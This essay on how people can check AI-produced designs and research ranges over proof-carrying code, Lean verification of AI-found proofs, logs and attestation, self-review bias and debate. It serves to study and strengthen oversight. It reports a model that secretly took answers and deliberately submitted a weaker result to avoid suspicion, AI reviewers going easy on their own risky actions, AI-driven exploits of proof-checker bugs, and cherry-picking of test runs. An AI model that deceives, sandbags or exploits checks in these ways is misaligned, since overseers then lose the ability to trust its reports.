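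Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that the output of a very capable system affects a world nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting the output whether its consequences will be good. In his view, a plan from a smarter system is worth having because it relies on things people don't know. If people could foresee all of a plan's effects, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field.

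John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He traces the intuition to a class of problems in computer science called NP, such as solving a set of equations, where finding an answer may be hard but checking one is easy. But problems belong to that class because their answers are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

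An overseer can avoid the problem in Wentworth's example because she doesn't have to accept every possible program. The pump firm can insist that each loop in the code have a fixed limit, which makes it easy to see that the program stops. How hard a design is to check depends partly on how its maker built it. But the overseer may have to turn down the best design because she can't check it.

Christiano's appeal to experience is harder to apply to safety. People do much of the checking in research and development by trying things out. A buyer learns that a smartphone has a poor battery by using it, and other laboratories find mistakes that a paper's reviewers missed. This record shows that checking is easy when people can try the thing and survive its failure. Yudkowsky is writing about systems whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. The pump is somewhere between these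 cases, because the firm can run it on a bench for months but can't use patients to find the remaining faults.

A claim that the pump is unsafe is also easier to check than a claim that it is safe. A critic can show that it is unsafe with a single sequence of key presses that causes an overdose. The sequence may be very hard to find, but once someone finds it, anyone can try it in a minute. Showing that the pump is safe requires ruling out every such sequence. People therefore need much less trust in an AI system to accept its report of a fault than to accept its report that there are none.

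### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Sceptics have since gained a more detailed argument, which holds even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a company whose AI agents research the safety of their own successor and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate looks good enough, the company puts the successor to work, and its tasks include assessing the next model.

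The argument begins with a distinction from Leike. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, so experts agree on whether somebody has done it correctly. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The problem is with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

Safety research has at least two tasks of this kind. One is deciding what a result means. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important just to see whether it behaves, so they measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests, and must judge how much they can learn from these. The other is combining many pieces of evidence into an overall estimate.

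People make mistakes at both tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues think an AI system's mistakes will be harder to find, largely because training and review remove the errors people notice and leave the others. Suppose a piece of work contains 80 ordinary errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the ordinary ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. She finds 74 of the 100. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are subtle, so a second, equally good review finds only 9 of the 26. Training on human approval repeats this filtering many thousands of times, so the model stops making the errors its graders can see but gets no training signal to stop making the rest.

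An AI system may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, and reviewers don't look for those. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but subtle features of the writing may also reveal the purpose, and a human reviewer would never think to check them. The volume of AI research will pressure reviewers to hurry, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for any person to follow.

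Scientists in other fields can recover from bad judgement because they can try again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea because of later experiments and Einstein's theory. But a company that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may already be using the model before anyone finds the error.

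Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to handle work that people cannot grade. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over, or they could break a hard judgement into easier pieces, as in proposals for debate between models. The first approach is hard to confirm because nobody can grade the task that matters. The second still requires somebody to combine the pieces into an overall judgement.

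The paper is an argument with examples, and nobody has yet measured whether AI research that has passed human review contains more hidden errors than human research does. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. But the filtering effect requires only a grader who sees some kinds of error better than others.

### Five checks with one blind spot

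Combining evidence can go wrong even when each piece is sound. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten research papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would make a strong case. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they fail together. (Christiano discussed this problem of shared uncertainty in 2020, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge.)

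The same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose the head of safety has five checks on the code, each of which misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If they are independent, all five miss it with probability

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared blind spot. Perhaps the same AI model wrote the tests, the simulator and the review, and it wrongly believes that fluid flows freely through a kinked tube. In 10% of cases, the flaw lies in the blind spot and every check misses it. In the other 90%, each check misses it about 11% of the time, independently of the rest, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. All five now miss the flaw with probability

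0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.10

That is about 10%, or some 300 times the first figure. Each check on its own is exactly as good as before.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

Suppose that safe pumps always pass all five checks, and that she is 70% confident this pump is safe before it passes them. If she treats the checks as independent, she should conclude that the chance it is unsafe is about 1 in 7,300. With the blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 24.

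More checks of the same kind won't help, because they can't bring the figure below 10%. A sixth check that doesn't share the blind spot would cut it to 2%, even if that check also misses a fifth of all flaws. A technician who clamps the tube on a real pump may therefore help more than another hundred reviews by the same model.

It is hard to know how large the shared blind spot is. Five passes look the same whether it is large or small, and knowing how often each check fails on its own doesn't reveal how often they fail together. To find that out, the overseer needs cases with flaws she already knows about, such as ones she planted. Even then, she won't find the blind spots she shares with the model, because she won't think to plant those flaws.

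### Automated researchers and hidden tests

Some results from Anthropic's research fellowship programme are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, inventing training methods, testing them and sharing the results.

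The agents could see their scores on three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour, but not the test questions. One further benchmark stayed hidden, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. A separate program scored the methods and rejected any that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor compared the paper with the code.

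For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, as one would expect from the arithmetic of shared blind spots.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety research and had up to eight hours to work on a proposal. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no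 better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests they didn't need the help.

These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite to explain why they chose this kind of problem. A hidden test decided which methods worked, so nobody had to find the agents' papers convincing. People had already made the fuzzy judgment that these benchmarks measured deception or flattery well enough. An AI system could search for a better pump alarm in the same way, and the head of safety wouldn't need to follow its reasoning if the alarm did well on bench tests the system had never seen. But somebody who understands hospital wards would have to make sure those tests included a kinked tube.

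## Can a machine supply evidence that need not be taken on trust?

People had to supply the hidden benchmark in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Sometimes, though, the machine can supply the evidence itself, in a form that anyone can check and that is equally strong whoever produced it. For example, a reader can confirm in a minute that no number repeats in any row, column or box of a completed sudoku, even if the person or computer that filled it in is untrustworthy.

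### Code that carries its own proof

In the 1990s, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to do this for software. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how an operating system could safely run a program from a source it has no reason to trust. Their answer, *proof-carrying code*, makes the program's author do most of the work:

1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. This is an exact statement of what a program may do, such as "write only to your own part of the memory".
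2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both together.
3. The consumer's software goes through the program that arrived and works out a mathematical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A proof checker confirms that each line of the attached proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and that the proof ends in that statement.
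5. If the proof passes, the program runs at full speed with no further monitoring.

In step 3, the consumer's own software works out the statement to be proved, so the producer can't substitute a valid proof of something else. The producer's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether the proof checker accepts the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement changes and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

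The consumer still has to trust the policy and the checking software. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes an attempt to make this trusted part as small as possible, which came to fewer than 2,700 lines of code. It also cites a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate the checker would have about one, but it is short enough for a careful person to read in full.

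### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge works for Anthropic. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that the company had made its stock market debut the day before, so it had a good deal to gain. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted he was publishing before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

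A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. That proof was much longer than a 1998 one about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recalls that twelve human referees spent four years on the 1998 proof and would then say only that they were 99% sure it was correct.

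The Lean community applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's release. These tests resemble the list of claims implied by the statement "it has been tested".

The first test is whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns a function ζ of complex numbers, and it fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

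Alpöge didn't write this line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.

Second, the code has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people did this and got the same file. Third, it has to prove that exact statement, not one that merely looks similar. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. Finally, the proof has to be valid, so the community ran it through several proof checkers written by different authors.

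Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, put his results online with instructions for repeating them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he notes that the quickest check takes under four minutes on a large computer. He also says he ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same AI that helped find the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in an ordinary review, but it matters little here because anyone who suspects Claude of faking a result can download the files and run the checkers without it.

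Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct and said that no human understands it yet. Many mathematicians consider that lack of understanding a loss. The head of safety at the pump firm could accept a proof that no one understands, as long as it proved the theorem she needed.

### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks proofs, accepted it. According to a post-mortem that skybrian quoted on the forum Tildes (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*), the kernel mishandled one kind of definition. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report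 that isolated the bug.

The standard defence is to use several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that Kumar bypassed this defence too. A second checker, nanoda, didn't share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and he showed that a single proof could exploit both.

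This weakens the earlier arithmetic about independent checks. Multiplying 20% by 20% makes sense if flaws get past each check by chance. But someone who searches for a proof that fools both checkers can find one that exploits an unrelated bug in each, and AI systems are good at such searches. By September, AI-driven attacks on the kernel had found three more bugs that could have let false proofs through. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists all three as fixed.

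That summer Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, built a stronger defence, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). It accepted the Riemann proof. Readers must still trust the foundations of set theory and the compiler and hardware that run the checker. Breitner also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

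A proof's source files can also be dangerous, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in these files can spoil the verification or destroy data. For the Riemann proof, the checkers therefore worked on an export that contained only the steps of the proof, stored as data with no executable code.

### What the theorem leaves out

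Bugs in a checker are rare and people can fix them. The pump firm's greater difficulty is writing the *specification*, the exact statement of what the design must do.

Suppose the specification allows at most L = 10 ml of a drug per hour. The pump's code keeps a running total, D, of what the motor has delivered since the hour began. Each turn of the motor delivers a small amount, s. Before each turn, the code tests whether D + s ≤ L, and if not, it leaves the motor off. The proof takes two steps:

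1. At the start of the hour, D = 0, which is below L.
2. If D ≤ L before a turn, then D ≤ L afterwards. Either the motor stays off and D doesn't change, or the motor turns and the total becomes D + s, which the code has just found to be at most L.

D can therefore never exceed 10 ml, whatever keys the nurse presses, in any order. (A full proof must also show that no other part of the program can start the motor.) This reasoning covers every case for this one property, which no number of clean test runs could do.

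The pump can still give an overdose if each hour is counted from the start of the clock hour. It can deliver 10 ml just before three o'clock, reset D to zero, and deliver another 10 ml just after. The patient receives 20 ml within minutes, and the theorem is still true. The firm can repair this by rewriting the specification to cover any period of sixty minutes and asking for a new proof.

Other harms are harder to write down. D is a number in the computer's memory that counts turns of a motor. If the tube kinks, the motor may keep turning while the drug builds up behind the kink, and the built-up drug can rush into the vein when a nurse straightens the tube. If the pharmacy supplies a solution ten times too strong, 10 ml holds ten times the intended amount of drug. A pump whose motor never turns also meets the limit, but the patient gets no drug.

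The *specification gap* is the difference between what a design provably does and what people need from it. Mathematicians argued publicly over such a gap in September 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof shows a smooth flow, acted on by an external force, developing infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI also produced a version in Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that this version passed when volunteers ran it through checkers they had written themselves. The logic was sound, but mathematicians disagreed about whether OpenAI's system had solved the intended problem. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof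 seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

The mathematicians had an official wording to argue over, because a prize committee had published one in 2000. A pump firm has to supply its own specification, and if it lets the AI system write that as well as the code, it lets an interested party choose what to prove. The system can pick a theorem that is true, easy to prove and of little use to patients, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor picks a convenient investigation. The head of safety can't read 17 million lines of proof, but she can read a one-page specification. She should write it herself or have someone who knows hospital wards write it.

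### Verified software from AI systems

Until recently, few firms would have considered such a proof. De Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI systems have quickly changed that. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The researchers gave it high-level guidance and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the formal proof.

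Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, report what they believe is the largest realistic software project with a verified core that an AI agent has built entirely by itself. The proofs cover the modules that only compute results, but not those that act on the outside world, for example by writing files. The agent also wrote the specifications that the code was proved to meet. If a firm built the pump's software this way, it would have a proof for the dose calculation but not for the code that drives the motor.

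Another project kept those two jobs separate. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated deployed cryptographic code into Lean and had two AI systems prove that it met mathematical definitions from separate libraries. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so it would reject any invalid proof the AI systems produced. The translation still needs care, because a mistake there would yield a true theorem about a slightly different program.

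Writing proofs is therefore becoming easier, but specifications remain hard to write. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that even open-weight models, which anyone can download, can now produce verified solutions to programming problems. They still describe the step from ordinary language to a precise specification as arduous.

### Could anyone prove an AI system safe?

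In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the method from ordinary programs to AI systems themselves. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of a given harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above a certain level of risk, developers should be responsible for providing such guarantees, as builders of other safety-critical systems are.

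Most of the difficulty is in meeting the condition "if the world model is right". If the world model leaves out kinked tubes, the pump will count as safe even if a kinked tube makes it dangerous. Nobody has a world model nearly accurate enough for a language model that advises doctors, writes software and talks to millions of people, or a formal definition of harm that most people would accept.

Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety researchers at the University of York, raises a related objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long argues that the methods of safety engineering run into unsolved scientific problems as soon as anyone tries to apply them to advanced AI in general. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely,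 they have to answer for things they can't control. Even for the pump, somebody has to decide whether the nurse who strikes a key twice is part of the system.

Dalrymple and colleagues think their research programme could plausibly deliver guarantees at a reasonable cost. A formal world model also has the clear advantage of stating its assumptions explicitly, so critics can challenge them. But the case for proof is much stronger for programs that AI systems write than for the AI systems themselves. If the pump's code comes with a proof of the right theorem, its overseer doesn't need to know what the AI that wrote it was trying to achieve.

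### Evidence for claims without a proof

No theorem will establish that an alarm is loud enough for a busy ward. For claims like this, the overseer has to rely on tests, but she can ask for evidence about the tests that doesn't depend on the AI system's word. Five kinds settle different parts of "it has been tested":

| Evidence | How it works | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The overseer repeats the tests on her own machine | Someone ran these tests, and she has all the results of her own runs |
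| Complete log | Software outside the AI system's control records every command and its output | Someone ran tests, and the report includes all the results |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from a file changes if the file changes | Together with a log, that the tests ran on this version |
| Reproducible build | Different people turn the same source code into identical programs | The version in the pump comes from the source code that people reviewed |
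| Hardware attestation | A chip signs a record of the program it ran | Someone ran tests, and on this version |

The right-hand column doesn't include test coverage or the step from the results to the conclusion that the pump is safe. An easy test is still easy when the overseer reruns it, and she can't learn anything about kinks from a perfect log of salt water flowing at a moderate rate.

Rerunning a test is the simplest way to catch an invented result. If the system reports that the alarm passed, the head of safety can press the button and listen. But one rerun is weak evidence about an intermittent fault. An alarm that stays silent in two of every forty tests on average will pass a single rerun 95% of the time, but forty in a row only about 13% of the time.

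Logs show how many tests the system ran before it chose which to report, the number missing from Milgrom's model. Sutherland's public log lists problems as well as successes. One of his checkers went through the Riemann proof in 175,187 pieces, and five of them hit a time limit and passed only after he raised it. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof at all. A log can also expose one way of falsifying labels, by showing that a model never opened the data it reported labelling.

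But the AI system must not be able to edit the log. A common safeguard is to put a fingerprint of each entry into the next, so that deleting entry 12 leaves entry 13 with a fingerprint that matches nothing. A system that controlled the whole file could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide a change, so the overseer should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere the system can't reach. Whoever reads the log also needs to see all of it, whereas the reviewer of Claude Opus 4.8's session saw only the end.

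**Fingerprints**, or *hashes*, can show that the software in a pump is not the version that was tested. The widely used method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint in the alarm test's log differs from that of the software in the pump, the head of safety knows that a different version was tested, without needing to understand either file.

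**Reproducible builds** let people check that a program came from the source code they reviewed, which fingerprints alone don't show. The pump runs a program that a compiler makes from the source, and someone could tamper with that program before it reaches the pump. If a second person compiles the same source with the same tools and gets an identical file, both programs came from that source, unless the same fault affected both compilations. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild of the Riemann proof, on a machine with no network connection, matched all of the original's more than 61.5 billion bytes.

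#### When the overseer can't have the design

All of this assumes that the overseer can obtain the design. The makers of leading AI models rarely let outsiders copy them, which makes the models hard to check. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, so outsiders can't confirm that a published safety assessment describes the model they are using. They also can't tell whether the published transcripts are complete.

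Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, proposes three steps. First, each released version of a model would carry a fingerprint in its name and run in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input, so that others could replay a test exactly. Second, the developer would run its safety tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or alter. The chip would sign a statement of which model and inputs it had processed, and the developer would keep the complete transcripts. This technique, called **hardware attestation**, replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's maker.

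Third, the developer would place an exact copy of the model in *escrow*, locked away until a date or event fixed in advance. The copy could be released, for example, once freely available models pose more risk than it does in every category that people track. Anyone could then compare the copy with the published fingerprint and check the old transcripts. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing the fingerprinted model, that it produced a given answer.

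The attestation step addresses the weakness of self-reports well, but on its own it lets a developer choose which results to publish. A developer, or an AI system running the tests for one, could do twenty sealed runs, each with a genuine signature, and publish only the best. To prevent that, the developer has to announce the tests beforehand, or the sealed environment has to keep a count of runs that nobody can reset. Escrowed material is opened too late to inform the decision to release a model. Like the later checks in Grossman's model, escrow makes false statements risky, which deters a company that expects to be in business when the material is opened.

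## Can a second machine check the first?

Logs and signatures can show which tests ran, but somebody still has to decide whether the design is good. The head of safety can't read all the pump's code. Another AI system could read it in minutes, though the easiest system to ask is the one that wrote it.

### A copy of the designer

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on ten language models. In one version, the model wrote a software fix and then rated it in the same conversation. In the other, the researchers pasted the fix into a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it, and asked the model to rate it. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

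Each repair had either passed or failed the software project's own tests. When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, it scored a random passing repair above a random failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when a user asked for the rating in the message after the repair, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. Scores rose most for the failing repairs, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

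The effect was larger for some judgements of risk. The researchers hid comments in the code that told the model to do something insecure, and kept the cases in which it obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help.

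Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend a decision once they have made it, and don't think these models were scheming. If an overseer catches a model going easy on itself, that is therefore good reason to discard the review, but weak evidence of scheming.

Anthropic's own test of favouritism looks much more reassuring. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed its models records of an AI agent's work, some of which included misconduct such as misleading a user, and asked for a safety score out of 10. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another leading model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the Claude label by less than 0.2 points, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 favoured it more. A repeat of the test for Opus 4.8 found no measurable bias, while Opus 4.7 had shown a bias of up to 0.4 points.

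Both results can be true because the two teams varied different things. Anthropic changed the name on the work, while Khullar and colleagues changed where it appeared in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues also tried changing the name, which usually moved a model's average rating by less than half a point. A small model that wasn't among those tested wrote all of Anthropic's records, so no model was judging its own work. A good score on Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent reviews its own code at the end of a session.

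This makes the bias easy to miss. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of other people's code may measure a score of 99%, then deploy it on code the checker wrote itself, where it scores 89%. At least in these fairly simple tasks, the pump firm can easily avoid the bias by pasting the code into a new conversation before asking for a review. Khullar and colleagues did not test very long sessions, and the models they used are now old.

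### Checkers from the same family

A copy of the designer has the same knowledge and blind spots even in a new conversation, so its approval adds little evidence that the design is safe. A different model from the same company may share some of those blind spots, because the company probably trained both on similar data with similar methods.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 depended heavily on related models. In its automated audit, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without its usual refusal training each ran about 1,300 investigations and scored the results. Opus 4.7 alone scored about 1,000 conversations for how well the new model followed Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends. Mythos Preview also screened the 780 test records for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read only the five that it scored above a threshold.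 In this check, the researcher would not have read any case that Mythos Preview missed.

Anthropic reports that its two investigators generally agreed, and that swapping one for the other would never have reversed the direction of a significant result. That shows the method is consistent, but both investigators are Claude models. Anthropic concedes that the constitution scores "may inherit that model's biases", and that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It doesn't think this affected the scores much, and cites its favouritism test as evidence.

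That test can't settle the matter, because an impartial grader can still share the mistakes of the model it grades. If two students learned from the same faulty textbook and one marks the other's exam, she will honestly mark the textbook's errors as correct. To detect this, Anthropic would need cases where it already knew the right verdict, or graders that had learned from different sources.

A model from the same family can still catch real faults. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 1,000 records of the new model's tests and flagged twenty for researchers to read. In one, Mythos Preview had obtained the answers to a prediction task without permission and used them to build unfairly accurate models. It then submitted one of the less accurate ones, because a near-perfect score might look suspicious. Mythos Preview had stated this motive in its reasoning,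 which probably made the case easier to spot.

#### Judges from three companies

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, compared Opus 4.8 with other companies' models using Petri 3.0, a tool that Anthropic created but Meridian now maintains. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran the scenarios, and both judged each one along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 had the best average score of any publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures, which included deceiving users and flattering them.

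The Petri scores are better evidence than the internal scores because they average three judges. If Opus 4.7 had been a full point too lenient towards its successor, the average would have moved by only a third of a point. But Petri used 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit, and simulated all the users and tools, which makes a test easier for Opus 4.8 to recognise. The three judges may also share some errors, since companies train their models on much of the same public text.

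Averaging judges' scores also hides their disagreements, which can be the most useful part. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that Claude had graded for political even-handedness. The two graders differed most over Meta's model Llama 4. People who looked into it found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. The graders were measuring somewhat different things under the same name, and a combined score would have hidden this.

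### Giving the checker an opponent

Someone still has to check the second machine's verdict. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the system that wins.

Suppose one system, Alice, designed the pump, and another, Bob, wins if he shows that it is unsafe. Alice supports "the pump is safe" with ten smaller claims. Bob attacks the claim that the alarm sounds when the tube is blocked. Alice supports that claim with ten more, and Bob picks the one about the pressure sensor. After four such steps, they have narrowed 10,000 possible claims to one, such as "the program reads the sensor before each turn of the motor." The head of safety has to judge only that claim, which she can check in a few minutes.

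The proposal rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of the ten claims below it must be false, and so on down to the lowest level of the argument. If Bob can always find the false claim, he will lead the judge to it, so Alice does best by defending only designs that are safe.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how debate can fail when that power is limited. Alice can easily produce a long argument with a flaw somewhere inside, and Bob may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the flaw. Alice may not know where it is either. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. If only one of the 10,000 claims in the pump debate is false and Bob has to guess which, he has one chance in 10,000 of picking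 it.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered with *prover-estimator debate*, in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into parts and another, the estimator, judges how likely each part is to be true. This avoids obfuscated arguments if small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. The paper's new method, which Brown-Cohen helped develop, removes both limits for the same class of problems.

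Suppose Alice argues that her model of fluid flow is sound because most of the 99 published studies support it, and she claims that 66 do. If most studies don't support it, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks a study at random from her list, he exposes her with probability of at least

17/66 ≈ 1/4

If Alice claims only 50 studies, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, so she needs a less sensitive argument even when her conclusion is true.

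Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the studies. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each step, and so after d steps it is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With three steps of this kind, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate just under 300 times would catch the lie with 99% probability, and each debate would require one human judgement. Checking every claim would require 99³ judgements, or about 970,000.

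It often takes far fewer false claims to overturn a safety argument. If the pump is safe only when all 99 hazards are under control, one false claim overturns the conclusion and ρ is 99. Bob can still win by finding the uncontrolled hazard, but guessing won't help him much. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use only people's verdicts and nothing about how they reach them. Their guarantee also assumes that the final human verdict is right.

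### How real judges do

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about long reading passages did not make judges more accurate. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024, when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Weaker judges did better with debates between stronger models, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the judge could see everything, including mathematics and coding. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

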